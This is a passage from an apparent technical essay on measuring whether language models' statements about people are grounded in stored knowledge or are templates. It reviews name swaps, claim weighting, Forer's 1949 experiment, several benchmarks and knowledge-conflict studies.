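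The evidence so far comes mostly from models that are small or old by current standards. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, and PRISM's largest model has 13 billion. Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion, and Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in one with 20 billion. The MIB benchmark includes more recent models, but the largest has 8 billion. Anthropic's comparison of Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a related method on a commercial model, but covered only a few names. These experiments require access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give outside testers.

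All of these tests use short answers, but even a short answer can be ambiguous. When prompted for the place where the band Don Broco started, Llama 2 7B produced "Bed", the beginning of the correct answer, "Bedford". PRISM includes this answer in its exact recall set, although the next token could have turned it into something else. A biography contains hundreds of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it as well as on the name. If a model has already written that someone is a Swedish author, a later sentence about Stockholm may follow from those words rather than from anything the model has stored about the person.

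## Open-ended descriptions of people

A biography contains many claims, and a model rarely words them the same way twice. To compare biographies of two people, a tester has to split each one into separate claims, recognize when both contain the same claim in different words, and decide how informative each claim is.

### Splitting, matching and weighing

Another language model usually splits the description into claims, and the result depends on how finely it splits them. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. A program could extract from it that Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was a command module pilot, or just that he was a pilot. If a tester replaces Collins with another astronaut, "was a pilot" will probably still hold and the full claim will not. The tester should therefore keep only the most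 specific version, so that one fact is not counted three times.

Splitting a description into separate claims also introduces errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different accuracy scores. For one method, only 86% of the extracted claims followed from the original sentence. The paper recommends discarding claims that don't follow. A tester should also use the same method for every name.

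A program can match claims by checking whether one *entails* the other, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. "Born in Uppsala" entails "born in Sweden", but not vice versa. The *CORE* method uses entailment to remove duplicate claims within one text. A tester could apply it across two texts by replacing both names with the same marker, then counting a claim as a survivor if the other text entails it.

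Claims also need weights, because trivial ones are easy to produce. A model can get a perfect accuracy score for a biography of Joe Biden by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could exceed 80% accuracy without conveying substantial knowledge. They therefore weight each claim by −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the claim is true, given only a fact that holds for nearly everyone in the data, such as "is a person" or "is famous".

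A name swap needs a slightly different weight. "Received many awards" is false of most authors, so it would get a fairly high weight in *CORE*, but a model may write it about nearly every author. What matters for grounding is how often the model *makes* the claim about other people:

*w* = −ln [mean of P(claim | replacement name)]

The score *G* from the earlier formula is then *w* + ln P(claim | name). The second term is never above zero, so *w* is the highest score the claim could reach. A claim that the model makes about everyone has a weight of 0, so it can't provide evidence of grounding.

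### Two biographies, claim by claim

Suppose a tester asks a model for a short biography of "the children's author Astrid Lindgren", then repeats the request with the matched replacement Margit Sandell. Both texts below are invented:

> Astrid Lindgren was a Swedish children's author, born near Vimmerby in 1907. She created Pippi Longstocking, and her warm, funny books have delighted generations. She campaigned against the smacking of children and won many awards.

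> Margit Sandell, born in Uppsala in 1921, was a Swedish writer for children. She is best known for *The Lighthouse Summer*. Readers of all ages still treasure the humor and warmth of her stories, which earned her numerous prizes.

The next table compares them using probabilities, also invented, that the tester might find after many runs with Lindgren's name and with a set of matched names.

| Claim about Lindgren | Closest claim about Sandell | Probability, Lindgren | Probability, matched names | *G* |
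|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's author | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Swedish | The same | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Born in 1907 | Born in 1921 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Born near Vimmerby | Born in Uppsala | 0.80 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| Created Pippi Longstocking | Wrote *The Lighthouse Summer* | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Books are warm and funny | Humor and warmth | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Delighted generations | Readers of all ages treasure them | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
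| Campaigned against smacking | None | 0.40 | 0.002 | 5.3 |
| Won many awards | Numerous prizes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

Five of the nine claims survive, or 56%, but they carry only 9% of the total weight (2.4 of 26.3) because the model makes the same claims about most authors. *MAD-Fact* (2025) also calculates accuracy as a weighted share, but it weights each claim by importance.

The surviving claims have different explanations. The prompt included "children's author." "Swedish" may come from stored knowledge, but the matched names also suggest that nationality. "Delighted generations" is twice as likely with Lindgren's name, perhaps because the model has information about her fame. Swapping in Agatha Christie's name would help check this.

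The two texts alone would not have shown whether the other claims were grounded. If the tester had started with Sandell, her birth year, birthplace and book would also have disappeared after the swap, even though the model has no information about her. Only the repeated runs distinguish grounded details from invented ones, and even they fail if the model invents the same details for Sandell every time.

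Both texts also give the same kinds of details (a year, a town and a best-known work), so a model can follow the template for an author's biography and still fill it with stored facts.

### One sketch for 39 students

Psychologists encountered the problem of claims that fit anyone long before language models existed. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in an introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. The statements included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life."

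Before learning this, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 |

The average rating was 4.26. Students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Thirty-eight said they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The student who accepted only five statements still gave the questionnaire itself a 4.

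In effect, Forer changed the name and kept the description fixed, and the students didn't notice that the description wasn't based on them. They were right to accept most of the statements, but they mistakenly treated a true description as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Forer argued that almost everyone has almost every psychological trait to some degree, so we learn little about a person from the name of a trait unless we also know how strong it is compared with other people's.

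A user who finds a chatbot's description of them accurate can make the same mistake, and flattery may make it worse. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people who received fictitious predictions about themselves, supposedly from an AI, found positive predictions more valid, personalized and useful.

### The matching test

Forer's students each saw only one description. The trick would have failed if they had been asked to pick their own from several. Such matching tests already existed, and Forer noted that they had supported some personality assessments by trained clinicians but not the claims of certain handwriting analysts.

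The same idea works for a model's biographies:

1. Choose several people whose names carry similar cues, such as five Swedish women who wrote for children in the same period.
2. Have the model describe each of them in response to the same prompt.
3. Replace names and titles with neutral markers, and delete anything that the prompt supplied.
4. Give a reader the masked descriptions and reliable information about each person, and ask which description belongs to whom.

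With *k* people who are equally likely in advance, the probability that a text describes person *i* is

P(person *i* | text) = P(text | name *i*) / [P(text | name 1) + … + P(text | name *k*)]

If the text is pure template, every term is equal and the answer is 1/*k*, so no reader can do better than chance. For two people and a single claim, the odds are P(claim | first name) / P(claim | second name), and the logarithm of this ratio is *G* with one replacement name. The matching test is therefore a name swap in reverse, in which the reader starts from the text and infers the name.

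Testing a whole description can also pick up evidence that is too weak to stand out in a single claim. The phrase "delighted generations" favors Lindgren over another author by only 2 to 1, but five independent claims of that strength would together favor her by 32 to 1. Claims in one biography are seldom independent, however, since the model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it.

Chance performance is easy to calculate if the reader must assign each description to a different person. A random assignment gets one description right on average, however many people there are. With five people, the probability of getting all five right is 1 in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 1 in 120.

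The meaning of a successful match depends on what the reader compares the masked texts with. If the reader uses reliable records, an invented birthplace doesn't help, because it has no connection to the real one. If the reader uses other biographies by the same model, a consistent invention helps as much as a fact. A false claim that the model has stored about someone is grounded, but it makes the match harder for a reader using reliable records.

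*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) uses a version of this test to check whether celebrity biographies still reveal their subjects after the names are removed. A language model reads the anonymized text and proposes the three most likely people. Removing names isn't enough to prevent identification, so one set of instructions for the anonymizer also tells it to remove scandals and unique achievements, such as a gold medal at a particular Olympics. A second model then tries to infer the person's occupation from what remains. A text that passes both checks is close to a template for that occupation.

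### NameRank

NameRank, a recognition measure that Li and Shi applied to 36 models, needs a reference answer for each person rather than the set of comparable people that matching requires. It sorts Li and Shi's 4,685 entities into 54 groups. Each model receives the prompt "Tell me what you know about", followed by the name and a short description of the person's role, employer and field. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if the model doesn't recognize the name.

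Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checks each answer for at least one specific, unguessable fact that goes beyond the prompt. The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but it can accept only claims it can verify. The score is the share of the 36 models that get credit, so a score of 0.12 means about four models recognized the person.

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
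| Named machine learning methods | 0.92 |
| Originators of such methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people and artifacts | 0.01 |

Invented entities provide a baseline score near zero. Li and Shi wrote reference answers for made-up researchers, founders, medalists, tools and papers, and ran them through the same procedure. Only the papers scored above 0.02, reaching 0.06 because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic.

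Models seem to recognize things with distinctive names more readily than the people who created them. The AI search company Perplexity scores 0.89, its co-founder Aravind Srinivas 0.75, and another co-founder, Johnny Ho, 0.28, although Ho won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Adding the creation's name to the prompt didn't raise the creator's score, which changed by −0.01 on average across 11 pairs of creators and creations. An earlier scoring rule had shown an improvement, but only because the models were repeating the name from the prompt.

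The prompts about the 80 system-card authors come closest to a name swap, because they all give the same description and only the name changes. Li and Shi take the low score on these prompts as evidence that models withhold recognition rather than make up a biography from the description. But the score can't distinguish the two, because an answer of "unknown" and a generic biography both score zero. Comparing the answers across the 80 names could show which one the models gave.

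In a breakdown of the variance in the yes-or-no verdicts, the entity accounts for 56% and the model for 9%. Of the 56%, 37 points come from the group an entity belongs to and about 19 from differences between members of the same group. The remaining variance, roughly 35%, reflects differences in which entities each model has information about, along with random variation. A swap on one model therefore indicates fairly well how widely known a person is, but less well what another model has stored about them.

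The scores also depend on the judge. Gemini gave credit to 57% of a sample of 538 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 to 58%, and GPT-5.1 to only 42%. The order of the groups stayed the same, but GPT-5.1 lowered the score for computer science faculty from 0.58 to 0.28 and for system-card authors from 0.07 to 0.00. A lenient judge may explain why a handful of models appear to recognize system-card authors.

NameRank also produces one result per person, instead of one per claim as a name swap does. A biography gets full credit for one verified fact, even if the model invented the rest.

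### Why similar texts can hide fabrication

The models that never answer "unknown" get credit for a confident biography only if it contains a true, specific fact. Across the whole panel, 34% of the about 128,000 answers that were not refusals earned no credit.

Measuring how closely each answer resembles the reference text would take less work than using a judge. A program can convert both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare the lists. Li and Shi tried this and found that answers that showed recognition had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, compared with 0.80 for answers that did not. The scores overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate the two groups.

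Embeddings mostly capture the topic of a text. A description of an invented career in the right branch of computer science mentions many of the same universities, methods and conferences as a description of the real one, so the two have similar embeddings. A wrong date or title hardly changes the measured similarity, although dates and titles are the kind of details that would identify the person.

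Measuring the similarity of whole texts would also mislead in a name swap. The biographies of Lindgren and Sandell share a topic, an order and a tone, and the claims with the highest *G* are only a few words each, so the texts would probably score as very similar. A tester might then conclude that the model had used a template. Low similarity would not reliably indicate grounding either, because a model that invents a different career for every name also produces different texts.

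### A subject who checks the claims

Forer's students were poor judges because the statements were vague. People can judge claims about their own dates, employers and publications much more accurately. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes, so the models are unlikely to confuse him with someone else.

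Of the 33 models in the results, 13 made no errors. The others made between one and at least ten. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and others gave Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes for his doctorate. Three credited him with a European Research Council grant he didn't have. Five named research groups he never belonged to, each with a different plausible acronym.

Many of these errors would be plausible for a French software researcher of about Monperrus's age, and some are close to the truth. Several models dated his 2008 doctorate to 2007 or 2009, and one called his program "AstOrGen" when the real one is Astor. The last error, like the model's answer about Karpathy, suggests that the model has partial information about the person. The grant looks more like part of a template for successful European researchers. A tester could check by swapping in the names of other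 French software researchers and seeing which errors recur.

The error count doesn't distinguish these cases, and it favors short answers because each additional claim could be wrong. The longest answer was about eight times as long as the shortest. One model replied that no widely recognized person had this name, which Monperrus considered correct but useless as a biography. The verdicts are unusually reliable because they draw on the subject's own knowledge, but each model wrote only one biography, all of the same person.

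### Claims about a user

Chatbots with memory also describe their users, whom they can't know from training. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) introduced MirageBench in *The Personalization Mirage* to measure how far such descriptions go beyond what the user has revealed. They wrote or collected 150 fictional personas. For each one, a model receives exactly three facts, such as that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. It then performs six tasks, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home.

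A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims from the answers of 12 models and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the user revealed | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing last weekend and loved it | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Has a modern, functional apartment | Is a software engineer | 10.5% |
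| Fabricated | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat | 31.1% |

The last two classes, which go beyond the evidence, together made up 41.6% of claims. This share varied less between models than between tasks. It ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, while it was 27.0% for gift suggestions and 57.8% for descriptions of the home. In letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were fabricated and only 7.8% were stereotypes, probably because such letters have to praise specific achievements whether or not the model was given any.

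A human labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim went beyond the evidence. The rule is strict enough that if the user asks for a weekend itinerary, "is planning a weekend trip" counts as unsupported because it isn't among the three facts. A claim's class also doesn't depend on the persona's full profile, so a correct guess counts against the model just as a wrong one does.

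A third of the personas fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who does yoga. Another third defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rest are neutral. Claims went beyond the evidence in 44.8% of cases for the stereotypical personas and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones, and the stereotypical rate was higher in all 12 models. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models filling in missing details with stereotypes. About two thirds of the gap comes from the stereotype class. However, the rate for neutral personas was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical ones, so the counter-stereotypical group is the unusual one. Unusual facts, such as a 500-pound deadlift, may give a model more to write about in a task like a dating profile.

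### Swapping the persona

MirageBench checks claims against evidence and does not swap names. It can show that no evidence supports describing a person's home as having "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants", but not whether the model would describe everyone's home that way.

A tester could check this by swapping in another user's three facts, keeping the task the same, and seeing which claims remain. If the plants are still there, they are part of a template for describing homes. The "modern, functional" apartment might disappear along with the software engineer, which would mean that description depended on the user's occupation. It would still be an unsupported guess, so the swap can't replace the judge. Changing one fact at a time would show which of the three a claim depends on.

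*UXBench Pro* (2026) applied a similar swap to a judge of chatbot answers. A judge given no information about the user preferred answers written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge was given the true profile, this fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile, which no longer matched the user, removed 57% of that drop and left the other 43%.

A random replacement changes much more than the person, as it does with names. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, had a model assign news articles to categories with the help of six articles from the user's history. They then replaced that history with others:

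| Replacement history | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A random user's | 10.1 |
| A similar user's | 3.6 |
| A mixture of other users' articles, matched on category and content | 0.9 |

Most of the first loss came from the change of topic. When the researchers supplied only the category labels of the six articles, swapping a user's labels for a random user's reproduced 86% of that loss. For users the model hadn't seen in training, the loss from swapping in a similar user's history was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

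A model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than one with the user's own, so a random user's history was much worse than none. A persona swap therefore both removes the right information and adds misleading information. Running the task with no facts as well would show what the original facts contributed.

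## Swaps in a supplied text: memory against the passage

When a prompt includes a passage about a person, a grounded claim should follow the passage. This is hard to check for a well-known person, because the model may give the right answer without using the passage.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, dealt with this problem by removing the names. To test whether a program could read a news story, they collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, each with bullet points summarizing it. They made about a million questions by blanking out one name or other entity in a bullet point. But a program could answer some of them without the article. After training on the *Daily Mail*, even a simple model would complete "Could Saccharin help beat ___?" with "cancer", because the newspaper writes about beating cancer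 so often.

"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" replaced every entity in its news articles with a marker. Software found all the expressions for each entity, so that each had one marker throughout an article. In one article, the BBC producer Oisin Tymon decided not to press charges against the presenter Jeremy Clarkson. Tymon became "ent193" and Clarkson "ent212", and the question was which producer would not press charges against "ent212". The markers were shuffled every time a program loaded the article, so the program couldn't learn that "ent212" meant Clarkson.

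The markers remove name cues and make stored knowledge hard to use, but they leave other shortcuts. Choosing the entity an article mentions most often correctly answers 31% of the CNN questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, scored 73.6% and 76.6% on the two collections with simple systems, and believed these scores were close to the highest possible. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) cites their work as evidence that replacing the names was less effective than expected. A current model trained on reports of the Clarkson incident might also recognize the story despite the markers.

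### Changing the answer or changing the name

Later researchers mostly kept real names in the text and changed only some of them. A tester can change the answer that the passage gives, or change the name of the person it describes. Suppose that a passage gives Astrid Lindgren's country of birth as Sweden, and that the model has never encountered anyone called Yuki Ishida. The model's answer should then depend on its source as follows:

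| Person in the passage | Country in the passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from stored knowledge | Answer from a name cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden |
| Astrid Lindgren | Norway | Norway | Sweden | Sweden |
| Yuki Ishida | Sweden | Sweden | None | Japan |
| Yuki Ishida | Norway | Norway | None | Japan |

The second row is a *knowledge conflict*, meaning the supplied text differs from the model's stored knowledge. An answer of "Sweden" would not come from the passage, but the tester couldn't tell whether the model had recalled the fact or guessed from the name.

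The third row changes only the name, so a model that guesses from the name will answer "Japan". If the model answers "Sweden", it could still be making a template claim, which the fourth row would reveal.

### Replacing the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the first kind of change. They took questions with passages that contained the answer, and replaced the answer wherever it appeared. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

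They tried four kinds of replacement, and had people judge 80 to 100 examples of each. The examples in this table are for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?":

| Replacement | Example | Judged grammatical | Readers chose it as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
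| Same type, taken from other answers in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not measured |

The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer, the replacement or something else, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + replacement answers)

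Their main model was T5, which reads the question and passage and then writes an answer. They fine-tuned one version on general questions and another on questions about news. When the replacements came from the same dataset, the general version rarely gave the replacement more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the news version did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither the replacement nor the original.

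The memorization ratio depended heavily on whether the model had seen similar questions in fine-tuning. The last column of this table shows what happened when the researchers added passages with changed answers to the training data:

| Test questions | Ordinary training | Training with changed passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but with answers that occur in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
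| New, with new answers | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| About news | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The ratio was already close to zero for new questions with new answers, so much of what it measured was probably the model's memory of answers from fine-tuning rather than general knowledge from its main training. The extra training also raised accuracy on unaltered passages by 7 percentage points for those questions and by 4 points for news.

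Larger models kept the original answer more often. On the first two sets of questions, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

T5's memorization ratio also depended on the quality of the passages used in training. A search program normally finds these passages, and some don't contain the answer. The ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked search results, and fell sharply when they used passages that always contained the answer. This makes sense, because a model that often receives useless passages in training gets better results by relying on its memory.

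The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the replacement, which often suggest that the edit confused the model. In a sample of 40 such answers, the model had invented 19. When the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". In another five cases, the passage contained a second correct answer that the researchers hadn't replaced. A model that could only copy words from the passage almost never gave the original answer, but at least 15% of its answers matched neither the original nor the replacement.

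### A contradicting passage that makes sense

Replacing one name can make a passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "London" replaces "Washington, D.C." in a sentence, which then describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still gave Washington as the capital. A careful human reader might do the same, assuming that the passage contained a mistake.

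Xie and colleagues therefore wrote new passages instead of editing old ones:

1. They asked a model a question without a passage, and had it explain its answer.
2. They chose another answer to oppose the model's. If the model had been right, the opposing answer was false, such as Néma instead of Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France. If the model had been wrong, they used the correct answer.
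3. They had ChatGPT write a passage that supported the opposing answer.
4. They used another model to check that each text supported its answer, and discarded questions where the first model changed its answer after reading its own explanation.
5. They gave the model one or more of these texts and had it choose between its own answer, the opposing one and "uncertain".

They tested eight models. These are the memorization ratios of three of them on questions about people, places and creative works:

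| Texts in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for the opposing answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Two for the opposing answer, one for the model's own | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One for each | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| One for the opposing answer, two for the model's own | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

The models nearly always chose the opposing answer when every text supported it. When one text supported GPT-4's original answer and two supported the opposing one, GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time. The results of such a test therefore depend heavily on what else is in the prompt.

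The comparison with single-name replacement isn't perfectly controlled, because the new passages were more coherent but also contained more evidence for the opposing answer. The one about Néma, for example, mentioned a royal palace there and an official government website. The amount of evidence seems to matter when texts compete. ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when both answers had a full passage, but only 18.8% when the opposing answer was given without one. Shortening the passage for ChatGPT's own answer in the same way made almost no difference.

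The tests also show that a model's answers about a passage are a poor measure of what it has stored. When ChatGPT received a single irrelevant passage, it chose its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. It evidently had an answer available, but the passage kept it from giving that answer.

### How current models respond

A single contradicting sentence is usually enough to make a newer model answer from the text instead of from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put 450 factual questions to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each question followed a sentence that gave a false answer, such as one that named David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. Claude repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

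These sentences contained no supporting story and no leftover details about the true answer, such as the Washington Monument in the passage about London. The result fits the view that such details caused much of the earlier resistance, but the models differ too much for the result to prove it.

In another version, the model first answered the question without the false sentence, then received the sentence with a remark that a new source disagreed. The models followed the false sentence less often in this version. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models also followed it less often on popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of questions in the least popular third and 53.8% in the most popular third.

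When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they nearly always followed the false sentence, but when it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who wants to know whether a claim comes from the passage should therefore tell the model which source to use and ask each question in a new conversation.

### Scoring how far a passage moves the answer

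A count of changed answers misses smaller shifts. If a passage lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 0.90 to 0.65, the most likely answer stays the same even though the passage had an effect. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure such shifts for each passage and each name. Their example is the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort". A model that read in training that Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are enemies may still describe them as unfriendly, but a model that reads that Susie hugged Alia has little information about them beyond that sentence.

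Their *persuasion score* compares the probabilities of all possible answers with and without the passage:

persuasion = sum over answers of P(answer | passage, name) × ln [P(answer | passage, name) / P(answer | name)]

The logarithm has the same form as the one in the score *G*, but it compares two prompts that contain the same name. If the passage changes nothing, the persuasion score is 0. The *susceptibility score* of a name is its average persuasion score over many passages.

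In the following invented example, a passage gives Norway as the birthplace of either Lindgren or the unknown Margit Sandell:

| Name | Passage | "Sweden" | "Norway" | Other | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren | Without | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Astrid Lindgren | With | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Margit Sandell | Without | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Margit Sandell | With | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.99 |

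The passage shifts the model's probabilities much more for Sandell. But a high persuasion score doesn't necessarily mean that the model switched to a different answer. If a passage confirmed that Sandell was Swedish, and raised "Sweden" from 0.60 to 0.98 with 0.01 for each of the alternatives, the score would be 0.42.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of fact, each with 50 real entities and 50 invented ones. This is in effect a name swap, because real and invented names appear in the same sentence patterns. They used six sizes of Pythia, an older open model. In the version with 6.9 billion weights, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the yes-or-no kinds. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none.

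Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Frequent entities almost never had high scores, while scores for rare ones ranged from low to high. A model may therefore still not follow the passage when the name is rare.

Popularity may also be the wrong thing to measure for some facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports, using a related persuasion score, that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted persuasion better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that for stable facts, such as who directed a film, popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits to the subject's database entry did not.

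### Planted errors in summaries

Unlike a question, a request to summarize or rewrite a text doesn't direct the model to the altered fact. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts by replacing names and other entities, then checked whether models kept the errors or restored the true entities. The summary prompt was only "Summarize the given text", with no instructions about mistakes.

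The replacements came from two methods. In the first, a program added random noise to BERT's internal numbers for the entity and chose the token in BERT's vocabulary nearest to the result. This might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr", but even a full name had to be replaced with a single token. In the second, GPT-4o chose a replacement of the same type and similar length, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

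Most of the entities didn't appear in the summaries at all, so the published rates of correction look low. GPT-4o restored 5.35% of the entities replaced by the first method and kept 10.66% of the errors. Among entities that appeared in only one form, it thus restored a third. The same calculation, which is Longpre's memorization ratio, gives these results:

| Model | Nearest-token replacement | Replacement chosen by GPT-4o |
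|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 5% |

The larger models restored more, as in the 2021 experiments. They also restored far more of the nearest-token replacements, which fit the text less well. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which checks only for the two strings. If the program had changed "Swedish" to "Sweden" in the phrase "Swedish author", a summary that only fixed the grammar would count as correcting a fact.

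GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the nearest-token replacements in the first quarter of a text, but only 1.0% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models attend more to the beginning. But most of the difference comes from summaries rarely mentioning anything from the end. Among the entities that GPT-4o mentioned by one name or the other, it restored 43% in the first quarter and 21% in the last.

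Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text, not their own knowledge, roughly halved their corrections. In a name swap, a model could likewise restore the original person's name, which would complicate the scoring.

### Biographies under another name

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies for *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023). Each paragraph contained the person's full name and nationality. They then replaced the name with that of someone from another country and kept everything else, including the stated nationality.

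One biography described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter who won the national 100-metre title five times. The researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara and had BART, an older model, summarize the text. BART wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although the text mentioned neither Japan nor any parents.

They counted how often a summary gave the new name's nationality in place of the one in the text, using 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. They compared BART with PEGASUS, another summarization model, after training both on the same news summaries:

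| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors, probably because it mostly copies. The passages it copied from the text averaged about 8.5 tokens, compared with 2 for BART. PEGASUS's low error rate therefore doesn't show that it lacks the association between names and countries.

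Ladhak and colleagues measured that association separately by having each model complete "is a citizen of" after a name, without a biography. BART chose the right country for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of the American ones. Across the countries, this accuracy correlated at about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries, for both models. BART associated American names with their country less strongly, so its small number of errors with those names may not mean that it relied more on the biographies.

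The first set of replacement names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, so BART might have stored the fact that Tsukahara was Japanese. The researchers therefore repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. BART still gave the nationality associated with the new name in 26% of summaries with Chinese names and 32% with Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French names. Most of these errors must therefore come from the form of the name.

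In any swap of this kind, it is worth checking whether the new name belongs to a known person. Replacing Richard with an unknown Japanese name contradicts nothing, because a French sprinter can have a Japanese name, but replacing him with a known Japanese sprinter creates an unintended knowledge conflict. The model may then rely on what it has stored instead of the passage.

The test detects only errors about nationality. A summary that gave the new person the wrong career or invented a hometown could still pass. To find such errors, a tester would have to split the summaries into claims and check each against the biography.

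When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of BART unchanged, the error rate for Asian names fell from 27.1% to 12.8% but remained the highest of the four regions.

### Placeholders and random names in reasoning

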